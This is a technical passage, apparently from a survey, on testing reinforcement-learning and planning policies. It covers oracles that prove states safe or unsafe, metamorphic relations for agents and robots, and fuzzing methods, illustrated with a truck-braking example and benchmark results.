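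### Why an unsafe verdict can cost more

The oracle can prove a state safe by finding a policy with one good action in each state it reaches, even if that policy loops forever. Proving a state unsafe requires ruling out every action, and a loop does not count as proof. Giannetti gives each state from which the opponent can force a failure a number that counts how many moves the failure can be delayed. Every available action in such a state must have an outcome with a lower number, until the countdown reaches an actual failure. For the truck, these numbers are 3 at $(7,4)$, 2 at $(10,3)$ and 1 at $(12,2)$.

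Proving that a state is unsafe can take more checks than proving that a neighbouring state is safe. From $(3,4)$, braking leads to $(6,3)$ and holding leads to $(7,4)$. The oracle can prove that $(6,3)$ is safe by checking four moves, all of them braking. It has to check 15 moves, three in each of five states, to prove that $(7,4)$ is unsafe. If the truck could delay failure longer, the number of move sequences could triple with each extra move, but many of them would pass through the same states, so the oracle could reuse those results.

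Proving a state unsafe can take less computation than proving it safe. If failure is close and hard to avoid, the search soon runs out of options, whereas a safe policy may have to handle many different outcomes over a long time. Schmalz and Jain found that on most of their benchmarks, the oracle could prove a state unsafe without searching deeply.

When the objective is to reach the goal, cycles play a different role, but the asymmetry remains. If actions are deterministic, one plan that reaches the goal is enough to prove that a state is recoverable. To prove that the state is a dead end, a plain search must check every state the agent could still reach and find no goal among them.

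### How fast are the oracles in practice?

Jain and colleagues compared value iteration, LAO\*, LRTDP and TarjanSafe on three kinds of problems. Some were planning puzzles with sliding tiles or blocks. Four were control problems from reinforcement learning, such as balancing a pole or following another car. The rest were versions of the truck problem, with one or two directions of travel, in which the truck could also drop its packages. For most of the problems, they trained several neural networks and kept the best one that was not completely safe.

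An automated search had found runs in which a policy failed. Jain and colleagues took up to 1,000 test states from these runs for each problem instance and gave each algorithm 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory per state.

Value iteration almost always ran out of memory while building its list of states, so the comparison excludes it. The forward searches decided almost all states in a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was the most effective overall on both safe and unsafe states. It often found a cycle that kept the agent safe, like the truck standing still at 9, and storing its "unsafe" verdicts avoided a lot of repeated work. LRTDP was consistently a little slower, but did slightly better on the hardest proofs that a state was unsafe.

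These speeds are probably partly due to the choice of test states. All of the states came from runs that ended in failure, so many were likely close to the failure, where proving a state unsafe means ruling out only a few moves. Unsafe states from the middle of a long, uneventful run might be harder to decide.

Jain and colleagues also tried searching only for 1-bugs or 2-bugs. This was slower for safe states, even though there were fewer policies to consider, because the search could no longer use cycles on which the new policy departs from the tested one. Negative verdicts were almost always much faster to reach, but they don't rule out a bug that needs more changes.

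Schmalz and Jain repeated the comparison on larger versions of these problems, with up to 80 variables and values bounded by 70. They set a limit of 15 minutes and kept the amount of memory the same. Prop-U ran out of memory while it was still listing the failure states. They also tried a version that uses binary decision diagrams, which describe a set of states by a branching series of yes-or-no questions instead of listing them. The diagrams could describe the failure states compactly, but they grew too large for memory after a few steps of working backwards.

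On the older benchmarks, iPI and TarjanSafe performed about equally well. Schmalz and Jain then added a problem modelled on the video game Flappy Bird, where a bird moves up or down to avoid obstacles and may or may not move forward at each step. When the bird reaches the right-hand side, it starts again from the left, so a safe policy must keep it flying forever. As in the layered problem, many paths run through the same states and all lead back to the start. On the safe states, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially compared with iPI's. On the unsafe states there was no significant difference, because the search could prove the starting state unsafe before trying all the paths.

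Schmalz and Jain designed Flappy Bird to expose this weakness, so results on it don't show how often the weakness matters in practice. iPI is still the safer choice, since it was never much slower than TarjanSafe on the other problems.

They also found that iPI was slower when it tried the tested policy's own actions first than when it tried actions in the order the model lists them. A policy that fails once may be right almost everywhere else, so its actions seem a sensible first guess. But all the orders found safe policies quickly, and sorting the actions took more time than it saved.

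### Finding the fault in a failed run

Once an oracle can decide whether individual states are recoverable, it can locate the decision that made a failure unavoidable. Jain and colleagues do this by working backwards from the failure, keeping the stored verdicts from one state to the next.

The coasting truck from the previous section passes through $(3,4)$, $(7,4)$, $(10,3)$ and $(12,2)$ before it overshoots. The oracle starts with $(12,2)$, where all three moves lead to a failure, and records it as unsafe. At $(10,3)$, two moves lead to a failure and the third leads to $(12,2)$, so the oracle records $(10,3)$ as unsafe too. At $(7,4)$, braking leads to $(10,3)$, which is already recorded as unsafe, so the oracle only has to investigate accelerating and holding. It finds that $(7,4)$ is also unsafe but $(3,4)$ is safe, so the fault was holding at $(3,4)$. Deciding the three unsafe states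 takes 15 move checks, compared with 24 if the oracle started afresh for each state.

When actions are deterministic, all the safe states in a run come before all the unsafe ones, so an oracle working backward through the run can stop at the first safe state it finds. It could also use binary search, which would need only about ten checks for a run of 1,000 states.

When actions are non-deterministic, a run can contain several faults, so neither shortcut finds them all. The oracle has to continue back to the start of the run and also consider outcomes that didn't happen. For example, if the truck's brakes held but might have failed, the next state on the run may be safe even though the decision that led to it was a fault.

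Locating faults is harder than confirming bugs. Confirming a bug requires only proving that the state is safe, since the failed run already shows that the policy can fail from there. Locating a fault also requires proving that some outcome of the decision is unsafe, which Jain and colleagues identify as the main new difficulty. When they timed the analysis of whole runs, TarjanSafe was again the fastest of the unrestricted searches, considerably faster than LRTDP and LAO\*.

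The search found a fault in 86% of the failed runs. In the other 14%, either the run was unsafe from its first state, so no policy could have been certain to avoid failure, or the search reached its limits before it could decide. Jain and colleagues don't report how many runs were of each kind. The difference matters because a tester can rule out a fault in the policy only for runs that were unsafe from the start.

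## What can a cheaper oracle still prove?

Where an exact oracle would take too much computation, the tester can settle for one that is sound but incomplete. Steinmetz and colleagues worked out what evidence such an oracle could use. Their main result is that bounds on the optimal cost prove a bug only if they amount to a better solution than the policy's own.

### Bounds on the optimal cost

Planning researchers have many quick ways to estimate what a task will cost without solving it. Most of them give an optimistic bound $h(s)$, which is never higher than the optimal cost. A pessimistic bound $H(s)$ is never lower than the optimal cost, and any plan provides one, however wasteful. For every state,

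$$h(s)\le V^*(s)\le H(s).$$

Take the truck at $(3,4)$ again, where the cautious policy needs eight moves. The truck has to lose four units of speed and can lose only one per move, so $h=4$. Suppose a quick search also finds a plan with six moves (brake twice, hold, brake, hold, brake), so that $H=6$. Since six is less than eight, the state is a bug under the cost objective, with a gap of at least 2. (The true gap, as before, is 3.) In general, whenever $H(s)<V^\pi(s)$,

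$$0<V^\pi(s)-H(s)\le V^\pi(s)-V^*(s).$$

This proof doesn't use the optimistic bound. The bound shows that the best plan takes at least four moves, but doesn't rule out that it takes eight. A tester who reported a bug whenever the policy's cost exceeded $h(s)$ would also report the quickest policy, which takes five moves. An optimistic bound can clear a policy whose cost equals $h(s)$, but it can't prove that a policy has a bug. If the objective is to reach the goal, the optimistic bound becomes a dead-end detector. A state that it recognises as a dead end can't be a bug, but a state that it doesn't recognise may still be a dead end.

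Comparing two states doesn't get more out of the optimistic bound. Suppose a tester changes a state $s_0$ slightly to obtain $s$, and the policy's cost jumps from 6 to 20. Let the optimistic and pessimistic bounds be 4 and 6 for $s_0$, and 5 and 9 for $s$. The optimal cost can then have risen by at most $9-4=5$, whereas the policy's cost rose by 14, so $s$ must be a bug. But the tester could have seen this from $s$ alone, because its pessimistic bound of 9 is already below the policy's cost of 20.

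The same thing happens with any other numbers. The policy can't beat the optimistic bound at $s_0$, so $V^\pi(s_0)\ge h(s_0)$. If its cost rises by more than the bounds allow, then

$$V^\pi(s)>V^\pi(s_0)+\bigl(H(s)-h(s_0)\bigr)\ge H(s),$$

and $H(s)$ would have confirmed the bug on its own. Alternatively, the bounds may show that $s$ is easier than $s_0$ by at least $h(s_0)-H(s)$, while the policy's cost falls by less than that. Then

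$$V^\pi(s)>V^\pi(s_0)-\bigl(h(s_0)-H(s)\bigr)\ge H(s),$$

which leads to the same conclusion. Steinmetz and colleagues show that there is no other way to confirm a bug by combining such bounds for two states.

### Finding a better run

To prove a bug, the tester has to find a solution better than the policy's, but not necessarily the best one. The policy's own run is a natural starting point, and Steinmetz and colleagues tried several oracles that use it.

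One such oracle applies when the policy reaches the goal. It passes the policy's plan to Aras, an existing program that tries to reduce the cost of a finished plan. If Aras succeeds, the state the plan started from is a bug.

The lookahead oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions from the test state and then returns control to the policy. If the policy does better after one of these sequences than it did in its original run, the state is a bug. This oracle works whether or not the original run reached the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues limited the depth to two because their networks were slow and a single run could take hundreds of decisions.

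The remaining oracles require that every action can be undone. Every failure to reach the goal is then a bug, as explained earlier, and the oracle needs no search. The same assumption also gives an oracle for plan cost. If a random walk led from $s_0$ to the test state $s$, one possible plan from $s$ is to undo the walk and then follow the policy from $s_0$. The state $s$ is a bug if the policy's own plan from $s$ costs more than this one.

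The policies were ASNets, neural networks that learn one policy for all instances of a puzzle. Steinmetz and colleagues kept only the instances that the policy could solve from the ordinary starting position, and generated up to 200 test states for each. For each puzzle with dead ends, they also wrote a program that decides exactly whether a state is solvable. The table shows the results for seven of the ten puzzles.

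| Puzzle | Failed states that were solvable | Failed states confirmed by lookahead | Solved states improved by Aras | Solved states improved by lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 100% | 97.8% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| Satellite | 100% | 88.2% | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 65.3% | 20.1% | 49.0% |
| Scanalyzer | 100% | 40.7% | 7.9% | 12.3% |
| VisitAll | 100% | 19.8% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
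| Floortile | 4.6% | 0.7% | 49.0% | 33.7% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 1.1% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 8.3% |

In Blocksworld, every failure was a bug in the policy, and lookahead proved this for about two thirds of them. In VisitAll, it proved this for only a fifth of the failures, presumably because the policy also failed from most of the neighbouring states. A low figure for lookahead can therefore mean that the oracle missed most of the bugs, as in VisitAll, or that there were hardly any to find, as in MatchingBlocksworld. Without the exact programs, the tester could not tell these cases apart.

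Nobody knows how many cost bugs the oracles missed, because optimal planning was infeasible on most of the puzzles. The high percentages for Aras in MatchingBlocksworld and Floortile are rough, since the policies solved only about 48 and 21 test states there, respectively. Walking back to $s_0$ confirmed bugs in at most 5% of the solved states in any puzzle, because going back and starting again rarely lowers the plan's cost.

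### Comparing easier and harder states

Software testers can also find errors without knowing the right answer. For example, they can check that a program that computes sines gives the same result for $x$ and $\pi-x$. If the results differ, at least one is wrong. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. A program that returned zero for every input would also pass this check. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies, points out that metamorphic relations are necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

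Earlier metamorphic tests of driving software used rules about single actions, such as slowing down by 25% in the rain. To write such a rule, the tester needs to know how the right action changes with the situation. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) avoids that need by comparing the results of whole runs. A state $t$ relaxes a state $s$ if, for every policy starting from $s$, some policy starting from $t$ succeeds at least whenever the first one does. If the policy under test succeeds from the harder state $s$ but fails from the easier state $t$, then $t$ is a bug.

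At $(8,3)$, the truck has the same speed as at $(9,3)$ and one more unit of room. Suppose a learned policy brakes from $(9,3)$ until it stops at exactly 12, but accelerates at $(8,3)$ and passes the limit. We can tell that this failure was avoidable without the stopping-point formula, because from $(8,3)$ the truck could have copied every move it made from $(9,3)$, staying one unit further back.

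The argument also works when chance is involved. Let $P^\pi(s)$ be the probability that the policy fails from $s$, and $P^*(s)$ the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If $t$ relaxes $s$ and the policy fails more often from $t$, then

$$P^\pi(t)>P^\pi(s)\ge P^*(s)\ge P^*(t),$$

so some other policy would fail less often from $t$.

Eniser and colleagues estimate these probabilities by running the policy 50 times from each state. They also use a faster method that runs the policy just once from each state, with the simulator's random seed fixed so that the same chance events occur in both runs. If the policy fails only from the easier state, they call the failure a seed-bug. Some other policy would have succeeded given those chance events, but it might do worse given others, so a seed-bug isn't always a bug.

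The policies were tested in three simulated games. In Highway, a car drives along a two-lane road among vehicles that keep a constant speed. LunarLander involves landing a spacecraft, and BipedalWalker involves walking across uneven ground. To make a state harder, the oracle adds a car at a safe distance in Highway, raises the ground under the spacecraft, or roughens the terrain in BipedalWalker. It tries up to 500 slightly harder versions of each test state. The changes are small because a policy that fails in the test state will probably also fail in a much harder version, which makes the comparison inconclusive.

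Highway was simple enough for an exact oracle, so Eniser and colleagues could check how much the metamorphic oracle missed. Averaged over eight 24-hour test runs, the metamorphic oracle found 71.2 of the 79.8 seed-bugs and 553.2 of the 588.7 bugs. A rule that flags the policy for changing its decision when the state gets easier found only 40.3 of the seed-bugs. In LunarLander, a search showed that at least half of the failures were unavoidable. The metamorphic oracle found about 59 seed-bugs there, and 98% of them also counted as bugs when the policy was run repeatedly.

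The oracle can also work in the other direction. If the policy succeeds from a test state, the oracle makes the state easier and checks whether the policy now fails. This found many more seed-bugs in all three games.

Some of these verdicts are more certain than others. In Highway, the other cars don't react to the agent, so if one of them disappears, the agent can drive exactly as before. This is a proof, like the one for the truck. A walking robot can't simply copy its steps on different ground, so the claim that smoother terrain is easier is only a reasonable assumption. It could be false if the robot's gait happens to suit a particular bump.

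Estimating failure rates from 50 runs is a more serious weakness. Suppose the policy fails on a tenth of its runs from a test state and from each of the 500 harder states. Some of the 500 estimates will almost certainly fall below the test state's estimate by chance, and the oracle will report a bug whether or not there is one. Eniser and colleagues judged 50 runs reasonable after limited experiments and left proper confidence bounds to future work.

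### Deriving the comparison from the model

A person has to design these relaxations for each game, but a program can derive them if the problem comes with a formal model. One approach uses simulation relations, which Robin Milner introduced in 1971. A state $t$ simulates $s$ if every action possible in $s$ is also possible in $t$ and leads to a state that simulates the one it reaches from $s$. Any plan that works from $s$ then also works from $t$.

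Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), use a more informative version, called a dominance function. It assigns a number $D(s,t)$ to a pair of states, such that

$$D(s,t)\le V^*(s)-V^*(t).$$

If $D(s,t)=3$, the best plan from $t$ costs at least 3 less than the best plan from $s$. If $D(s,t)=-2$, the best plan from $t$ costs at most 2 more. A value of $-\infty$ gives no information about the pair.

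Since the policy's cost from $s$ can't be lower than the optimal cost, it follows that

$$V^*(t)\le V^*(s)-D(s,t)\le V^\pi(s)-D(s,t).$$

If the policy's cost from $t$ is higher than the right-hand side, $t$ is a bug. Suppose $t$ contains an obstacle that $s$ lacks, and driving around it costs at most 2, so $D(s,t)=-2$. If the policy reaches the goal at a cost of 10 from $s$ and 15 from $t$, there must be a plan from $t$ that costs at most 12. So $t$ is a bug with a gap of at least 3, even though it is harder than $s$. The relaxations of Eniser and colleagues can't detect such cases, because they require $t$ to be at least as easy as $s$.

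This is consistent with the theorem that a second state adds nothing, because the theorem only covers bounds that the tester works out for each state separately, which carry no information about how the two states are related. A dominance function supplies this information. It turns a run from $s$ into a pessimistic bound for $t$, and a bound lower than the policy's cost from $t$ confirms the bug. In the truck example, the better solution from $(8,3)$ was the run from $(9,3)$, moved back by one unit. So the metamorphic oracle also has to find something better than the policy's run, and it derives this from the policy's behaviour in other states.

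The program computes a dominance function by dividing the problem's variables into groups, deriving a function for each group and adding the results. This takes time polynomial in the size of the groups, which Eisenhut and colleagues kept small. The program needs to do this only once per problem, and can then compare any two states quickly.

Their simplest oracle changes one variable of the test state at a time and runs the policy from up to ten of the resulting states. A more elaborate oracle records the lowest known upper bound for every state encountered so far. Each new run can lower the bounds for other states, so the oracle sometimes identifies a state as a bug after earlier failing to flag it. It can also use bounds from Aras or a planner and spread them to related states in the same way.

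Eisenhut and colleagues compared the oracles on the same puzzles and ASNet policies that Steinmetz and colleagues used. The table shows the percentage of test states each oracle reported as bugs, counting both failures and suboptimal plans. "Search" means Aras if the policy reached the goal and a fast planner if it didn't.

| Puzzle | Search | Ten altered states | Shared bounds | Shared bounds and search |
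|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 84.1% | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.1% |
| Satellite | 54.5% | 42.7% | 52.7% | 58.1% |
| Transport | 35.3% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 35.4% |
| Storage | 32.6% | 10.8% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Blocksworld | 28.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.7% |

Comparing states without any search was nearly as good as searching in Satellite but useless in Blocksworld. Its main advantage is speed. When Eisenhut and colleagues combined the shared bounds with a short search, the oracle found bugs faster than the longer searches did, and in three puzzles the best of the longer searches needed more than half an hour to catch up. The combination in the last column was the most reliable overall, but in Blocksworld the two-step lookahead that hands back to the policy did better, confirming 59.7%.

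Sievers and colleagues also looked for better runs using intermediate policies from training. They kept 20 of these policies and ran up to five for each test state. Even a policy that never reaches the goal can be useful if it finds a better route to some state on the tested policy's run, because the oracle can join the two runs at that state.

An experiment on a newer set of puzzles measured the share of the policy's failures that each oracle could prove avoidable. In Blocksworld, search alone confirmed 27.3%, search with shared bounds 48.1%, and comparison with rivals 35.4%. All three together confirmed 75.0%, so the methods complement each other considerably. But every Blocksworld state is solvable, which means every failure was avoidable, and even this combination, the strongest oracle available, missed a quarter of them.

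Comparing a policy with others from the same training process is less useful when the training went badly. In Sokoban, the policy solved only 7 of the 43 problems, and the best ten policies together solved 8. Comparison confirmed 6.1% of the failures as bugs, while search confirmed 60.1%.

### Relations for robots and other agents

Most robots and software agents have no formal model from which a program could derive a dominance function. Since 2025, several groups have written metamorphic relations for such agents by hand. These relations differ greatly in what a violation proves.

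*MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) takes its relations from logic and geometry. If an agent reports that A is east of B and B is east of C, it must not deny that A is east of C. Its distance estimates must also satisfy the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from A to C can't exceed the distance through B. Xu and colleagues tested six agents based on models that process images and text, and found 90,422 errors. The agents' average scores were between 0.44 and 0.52, compared with 0.96 for people.

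If a set of answers is inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, but the relation doesn't show which. A wrong answer also need not lead to a wrong action. Xu and colleagues give the example of a 1.7-metre-tall agent that takes a 2-metre door to be 1.8 metres high and still gets through.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, look at actions. They test agents that have to find an object in a simulated home, using four changes that should never make the route shorter:

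- The agent first heads for a different object.
- It takes an unrelated action halfway through.
- Its camera has a narrower field of view.
- The lighting or the materials in the room are different.

In one test, an agent took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when Wu and colleagues added an intermediate goal. As with the truck, the second run proves that the first was not optimal, because the shorter route would also have worked in the original task.

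A shorter second run proves that a planner with a complete map could have done better, but another policy with the agent's limited view might not have. These agents don't know where the object is and see only part of the home at a time, so the agent may not have made a bad decision. Someone who looks for their keys in the most likely room first has acted sensibly, even if the keys turn out to be in another room. Wu and colleagues say one of the violations occurred because the detour showed the agent more of the home early on.

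This also affects how to read their overall violation rate of 31.9%. They count a violation whenever the second run is even one step shorter. If the changes only sent the agent on another random search, the second run would be shorter almost half the time. The rate may therefore mostly measure how much the agents' routes vary.

*MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) offers proofs of nine relations for reinforcement-learning agents, but the proofs depend on three assumptions: small changes in the state or action have limited effects, the agent always chooses the same action in the same state, and the environment is the only source of chance. One relation requires a slight change in the starting state to cause only a slight change in the first action. Others require repeated runs from the same start to be similar, or a longer run to collect more reward than a shorter one.

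When there are only a few possible actions, the rule about slight changes can't hold everywhere. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Any policy that uses both pushes, including a perfect one, must switch between them somewhere. Two almost identical states on either side of that boundary get opposite actions, which violates the rule.

Li and colleagues also have to decide how much two runs may differ. They set these thresholds so that the original agent never violates a relation, and then test altered copies of it. Each relation detected 84% of the altered copies on average. The method can show that a new version of an agent behaves differently from the old one, and Li and colleagues recommend these thresholds only for that purpose. But it can't find a bug in the original, whose behaviour it takes to be correct. Nor is different always worse.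 In CartPole, 4 of the 80 altered agents completed at least as many tasks as the original, as did 5 of the 80 in BipedalWalker. (Li and colleagues kept them in the count because they might still behave badly in some states.)

The choice of threshold matters even more in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026), which tests models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. A robot told to "grab the apple" should move much as it did when told to "pick the apple", and an irrelevant object or slightly brighter light shouldn't change its course. If the apple moves, the path should change accordingly, and "don't pick the apple" should change it substantially.

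Valle and colleagues started from runs in which the robot had succeeded and made 9,320 altered versions. With a tolerance of 0.1 metres between the original and altered paths, they counted 7,182 violations, or 77% of the pairs. The rate was 48% at 0.2 metres and 25% at 0.3 metres. We can learn little about the robots from these rates, because the three tolerances were chosen to lie near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances from a preliminary analysis, so about 80%, 50% and 20% of the pairs were bound to exceed them.

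Valle and colleagues describe the violations as potential faults, because a robot that takes a different path to the apple may have done nothing wrong. The violations are still useful for deciding which runs a person should look at. Those that two experts reviewed included collisions, unstable movements and needlessly long paths, which the usual check for task success often misses.

For language-model agents that work in software, the relation is usually between final results. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) pairs two descriptions of the same task, such as booking a meeting, and requires both runs to leave the system in the same state, whatever steps the agent takes. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar checks for AI browser extensions, including some that manipulate hidden text on a web page.

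If the two runs end differently, at least one went wrong, provided that the two requests ask for the same thing. Similar requests can differ in meaning. An agent that only suggests a time has arguably carried out "Find a time on Friday to meet Anna" correctly, but not "Book a meeting with Anna on Friday". If the requests are equivalent and one run did what the user wanted, that run proves that the other run's failure was avoidable, since both started from the same state. The tester still has to know which result the user wanted.

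## Which states should be put to the oracle?

An exact oracle checks only the states the tester gives it, so the number of bugs it reports depends on how the tester chooses those states. In *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (2024), Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues tested the same policies with the same oracle on sets of states generated by different methods. In the puzzle Storage, the oracle confirmed 47.6% of the states in one set as bugs and 81.4% of those in another.

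Most testers generate their states by fuzzing, which means producing many tests automatically and often steering them towards likely failures.

### Random walks

Steinmetz and colleagues start with a pool that contains only the puzzle's ordinary starting position. Their fuzzer then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random state from the pool and a random walk length between one and five.
2. At each step of the walk, discard any action that a quick check shows to lead to a dead end, and choose randomly among the rest.
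3. Add the state where the walk ends to the pool.

It stops at 200 states or after five hours. Later walks can start where earlier ones ended, so the pool gradually spreads away from the starting position.

The fuzzer can optionally bias the walk towards states from which the policy takes longer to reach the goal. To do this, it runs the policy from each state that the next action could lead to. If the policy needs 10, 30 and 60 steps from three such states, the walk moves to them with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. If the policy fails from a state, the fuzzer considers adding that state to the pool but doesn't continue the walk through it, because a varied set of bugs is more interesting than a cluster of neighbouring ones.

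An optional novelty filter admits a state to the pool only if it contains a pair of variable values that no state in the pool has. For the truck, which has only a position and a speed, the filter would only remove duplicates. In a puzzle with dozens of variables, it also rejects new states whose pairs all appear in states already in the pool.

The table shows the effect of each option. Each percentage is the share of test states from which the policy failed even though the goal was still reachable. A bug region is a connected group of such states, counted per puzzle instance.

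| Puzzle | Bugs, no bias | Bugs, with bias | Bug regions, no filter | Bug regions, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 16.9% | 85.7% | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Blocksworld | 8.5% | 64.4% | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Transport | 17.7% | 50.9% | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Storage | 21.0% | 44.5% | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| VisitAll | 79.9% | 86.9% | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 5.9% | 1.1% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The bias helped a lot in most puzzles. It backfired in MatchingBlocksworld, presumably because the states where the policy does worst there are mostly dead ends, which aren't bugs. The filter hardly changed the share of bugs in most puzzles, and in Storage it lowered the share from 51.3% to 44.5%. A tester who looked only at the bug count would have switched the filter off, but the bugs found in Storage with the filter formed seven regions per instance, compared with only about one without it.

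Computing the bias also takes time, since the fuzzer has to run the policy from every neighbouring state. In the instances that Steinmetz and colleagues timed, the biased fuzzer took longer to find its first bug but tended to find more in the end.

### Biases that look at the shape of a run

A policy may take a long time to reach the goal because it acts badly or because the goal is far away, and the bias towards long runs can't tell the difference. Eisenhut and colleagues therefore compare the cost of the policy's run with an estimate of what it should have cost. Let $c(s_i,s_j)$ be the policy's cost of getting from a state $s_i$ to a later state $s_j$ on its run. Let $h(s,t)$ be an estimate of the cheapest way from $s$ to $t$, and $h(s)$ an estimate of the cheapest way from $s$ to the goal. They define three biases, each of which uses the largest value over all pairs of states on the run:

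- Detour, $c(s_i,s_j)-h(s_i,s_j)$, is high if there seems to be a much cheaper way from $s_i$ to $s_j$.
- Loopiness, $c(s_i,s_j)-h(s_j,s_i)$, is high if the policy has travelled a long way but could easily get back to where it was.
- Surface, $c(s_i,s_j)-\bigl(h(s_i)-h(s_j)\bigr)$, is high if the policy has spent a lot without getting much closer to the goal.

The cautious truck policy takes eight moves from $(3,4)$, where five would do. With exact distances, its detour value is $8-5=3$, which equals its gap under the cost objective. A fuzzer that used exact distances would therefore do the same job as the oracle and need as much computation. In practice, the fuzzer uses a fast estimate from a simplified problem in which actions never undo anything. Such estimates can make a perfect policy look faulty. If the estimate for the truck were four moves, the quickest policy would get a detour value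 of 1. This does no harm, because the oracle still has to confirm each bug.

| Puzzle | Unguided walk | Bias towards long runs | Best of the three new biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 47.6% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Woodworking | 55.6% | 78.2% | 88.5% |
| Beluga (unloading aircraft parts) | 35.9% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| Floortile | 11.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Guided walks usually beat unguided ones, but the older bias often accounts for most of the gain. The best method was one of the three new biases in 12 of the 18 combinations of puzzle and policy type. This is only weak evidence for the new biases, because one of them would come first in about 11 of the 18 if all five methods were equally good. The gains of ten percentage points in Beluga and Woodworking are more convincing. Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further biases would achieve much more, since even exact distances generally gave no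 huge improvement.

They also compared equal numbers of states for each method, without counting the time taken to generate them. *Action Policy Testing with Heuristic-Based Bias Functions* (Schuler, Eisenhut et al., 2023) reports that in one hour, the unguided walk reached the limit of 100 states on every Satellite task, while a walk guided by the surface bias averaged 37. A tester with little time may find more bugs with the unguided walk, unless judging a state takes much longer than generating it.

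### Steering chance towards failure

When actions have several possible outcomes, the fuzzer can let the policy choose the actions while the fuzzer picks the outcomes. Jain and colleagues pick outcomes using an estimate of how close each state is to failure. For the truck, the estimate could be the distance to position 13.

Suppose the truck brakes at $(6,3)$ and the brakes may fail. If they work, the truck moves to $(8,2)$, five units from failure. If they don't, it moves to $(9,3)$, four units from failure, so the fuzzer makes the brakes fail. When two outcomes are equally close to failure, the fuzzer searches further ahead until one is closer. A randomized version samples outcomes with weights $e^{-\text{distance}}$, which gives the brake failure a probability of 73%.

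Jain and colleagues ran five versions of the fuzzer 1,000 times each on every problem instance. They report that guided sampling found "many more" failing runs than uniform sampling, but don't say how many times more overall. Versions with unlimited lookahead had the clearest advantage and took by far the longest. Guidance made no difference in the four control problems, which are deterministic, or in the block-stacking puzzles, where no version found a failure.

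Every run this fuzzer finds is possible, but some may be extremely unlikely. If a crash requires three independent brake failures and each has a probability of one in a thousand, it will happen about once in a billion attempts. The share of fuzzed runs that fail therefore doesn't measure the accident rate.

### Fuzzing with only a simulator

MDPFuzz, the fuzzer that Pang and colleagues introduced, needs only a simulator. It picks a starting state from a pool, changes it slightly and runs the policy. It favours starting states where small changes have a large effect on the policy's reward. If the policy crashes, the fuzzer saves the test. Otherwise, it adds the altered state to the pool if the reward fell or if the run looked unfamiliar. To judge familiarity, it fits a probability model to the states seen so far and computes

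$$p(s_0)\prod_t \frac{p(s_t,s_{t+1})}{p(s_t)},$$

where each fraction estimates how likely the next state is, given the current one. A low value marks an unfamiliar run.

Pang and colleagues found more failures with this coverage model than without it. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, tried to confirm the result and found serious errors in the original code. In one environment, for example, the pool filled with the final states of runs instead of their starting states. After they corrected the errors, the simpler fuzzer without the coverage model did better in three of the four original environments.

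They then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests in seven environments. The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many failures as the other, with 33% more in CARLA and nearly three times as many in ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The slowness of computing coverage can't explain the difference, because both fuzzers ran the same number of tests. Trying other settings for the coverage model didn't change the result either.

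Both fuzzers beat purely random tests in six of the seven environments. Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing for 12 hours each, using an updated version of MDPFuzz. They clustered similar failing runs to estimate how many kinds of failure each method found. The table shows the averages for five of the six methods.

| Method | Walking robot: crashes | Kinds | CARLA: crashes | Kinds |
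|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA but the fewest kinds of crash, and its crash count there varied by more than half between repetitions. Random testing did surprisingly well, partly because it spends no time selecting tests. The methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting states, so a tester who uses only one fuzzer will miss many crashes.

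Rewards are a poor guide for choosing tests when a policy is already good. Lin and colleagues point out that every successful run in CartPole earns the same reward, so a fuzzer can't use reward to distinguish a near-failure from an easy success. Their method spreads tests evenly and tries the hardest tasks early. If a setting ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test uses 1, the value furthest from those already tried. The method found a first failure with less than half the effort of random testing. Mehta and colleagues also spread their tests, using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each setting into as many slices as there are tests and uses each slice once.

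### Finding different bugs

A developer may learn less from a thousand crashes with one cause than from ten with different causes. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposed using quality-diversity search, which sorts tests by the behaviour they provoke and keeps the best test of each type. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues later reported in *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing* that the search found more varied failures without significantly reducing their number. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, however, their implementation of the 2024 method, QDFuzz, found barely more kinds of failure than random testing did for the walking robot, and fewer in CARLA.

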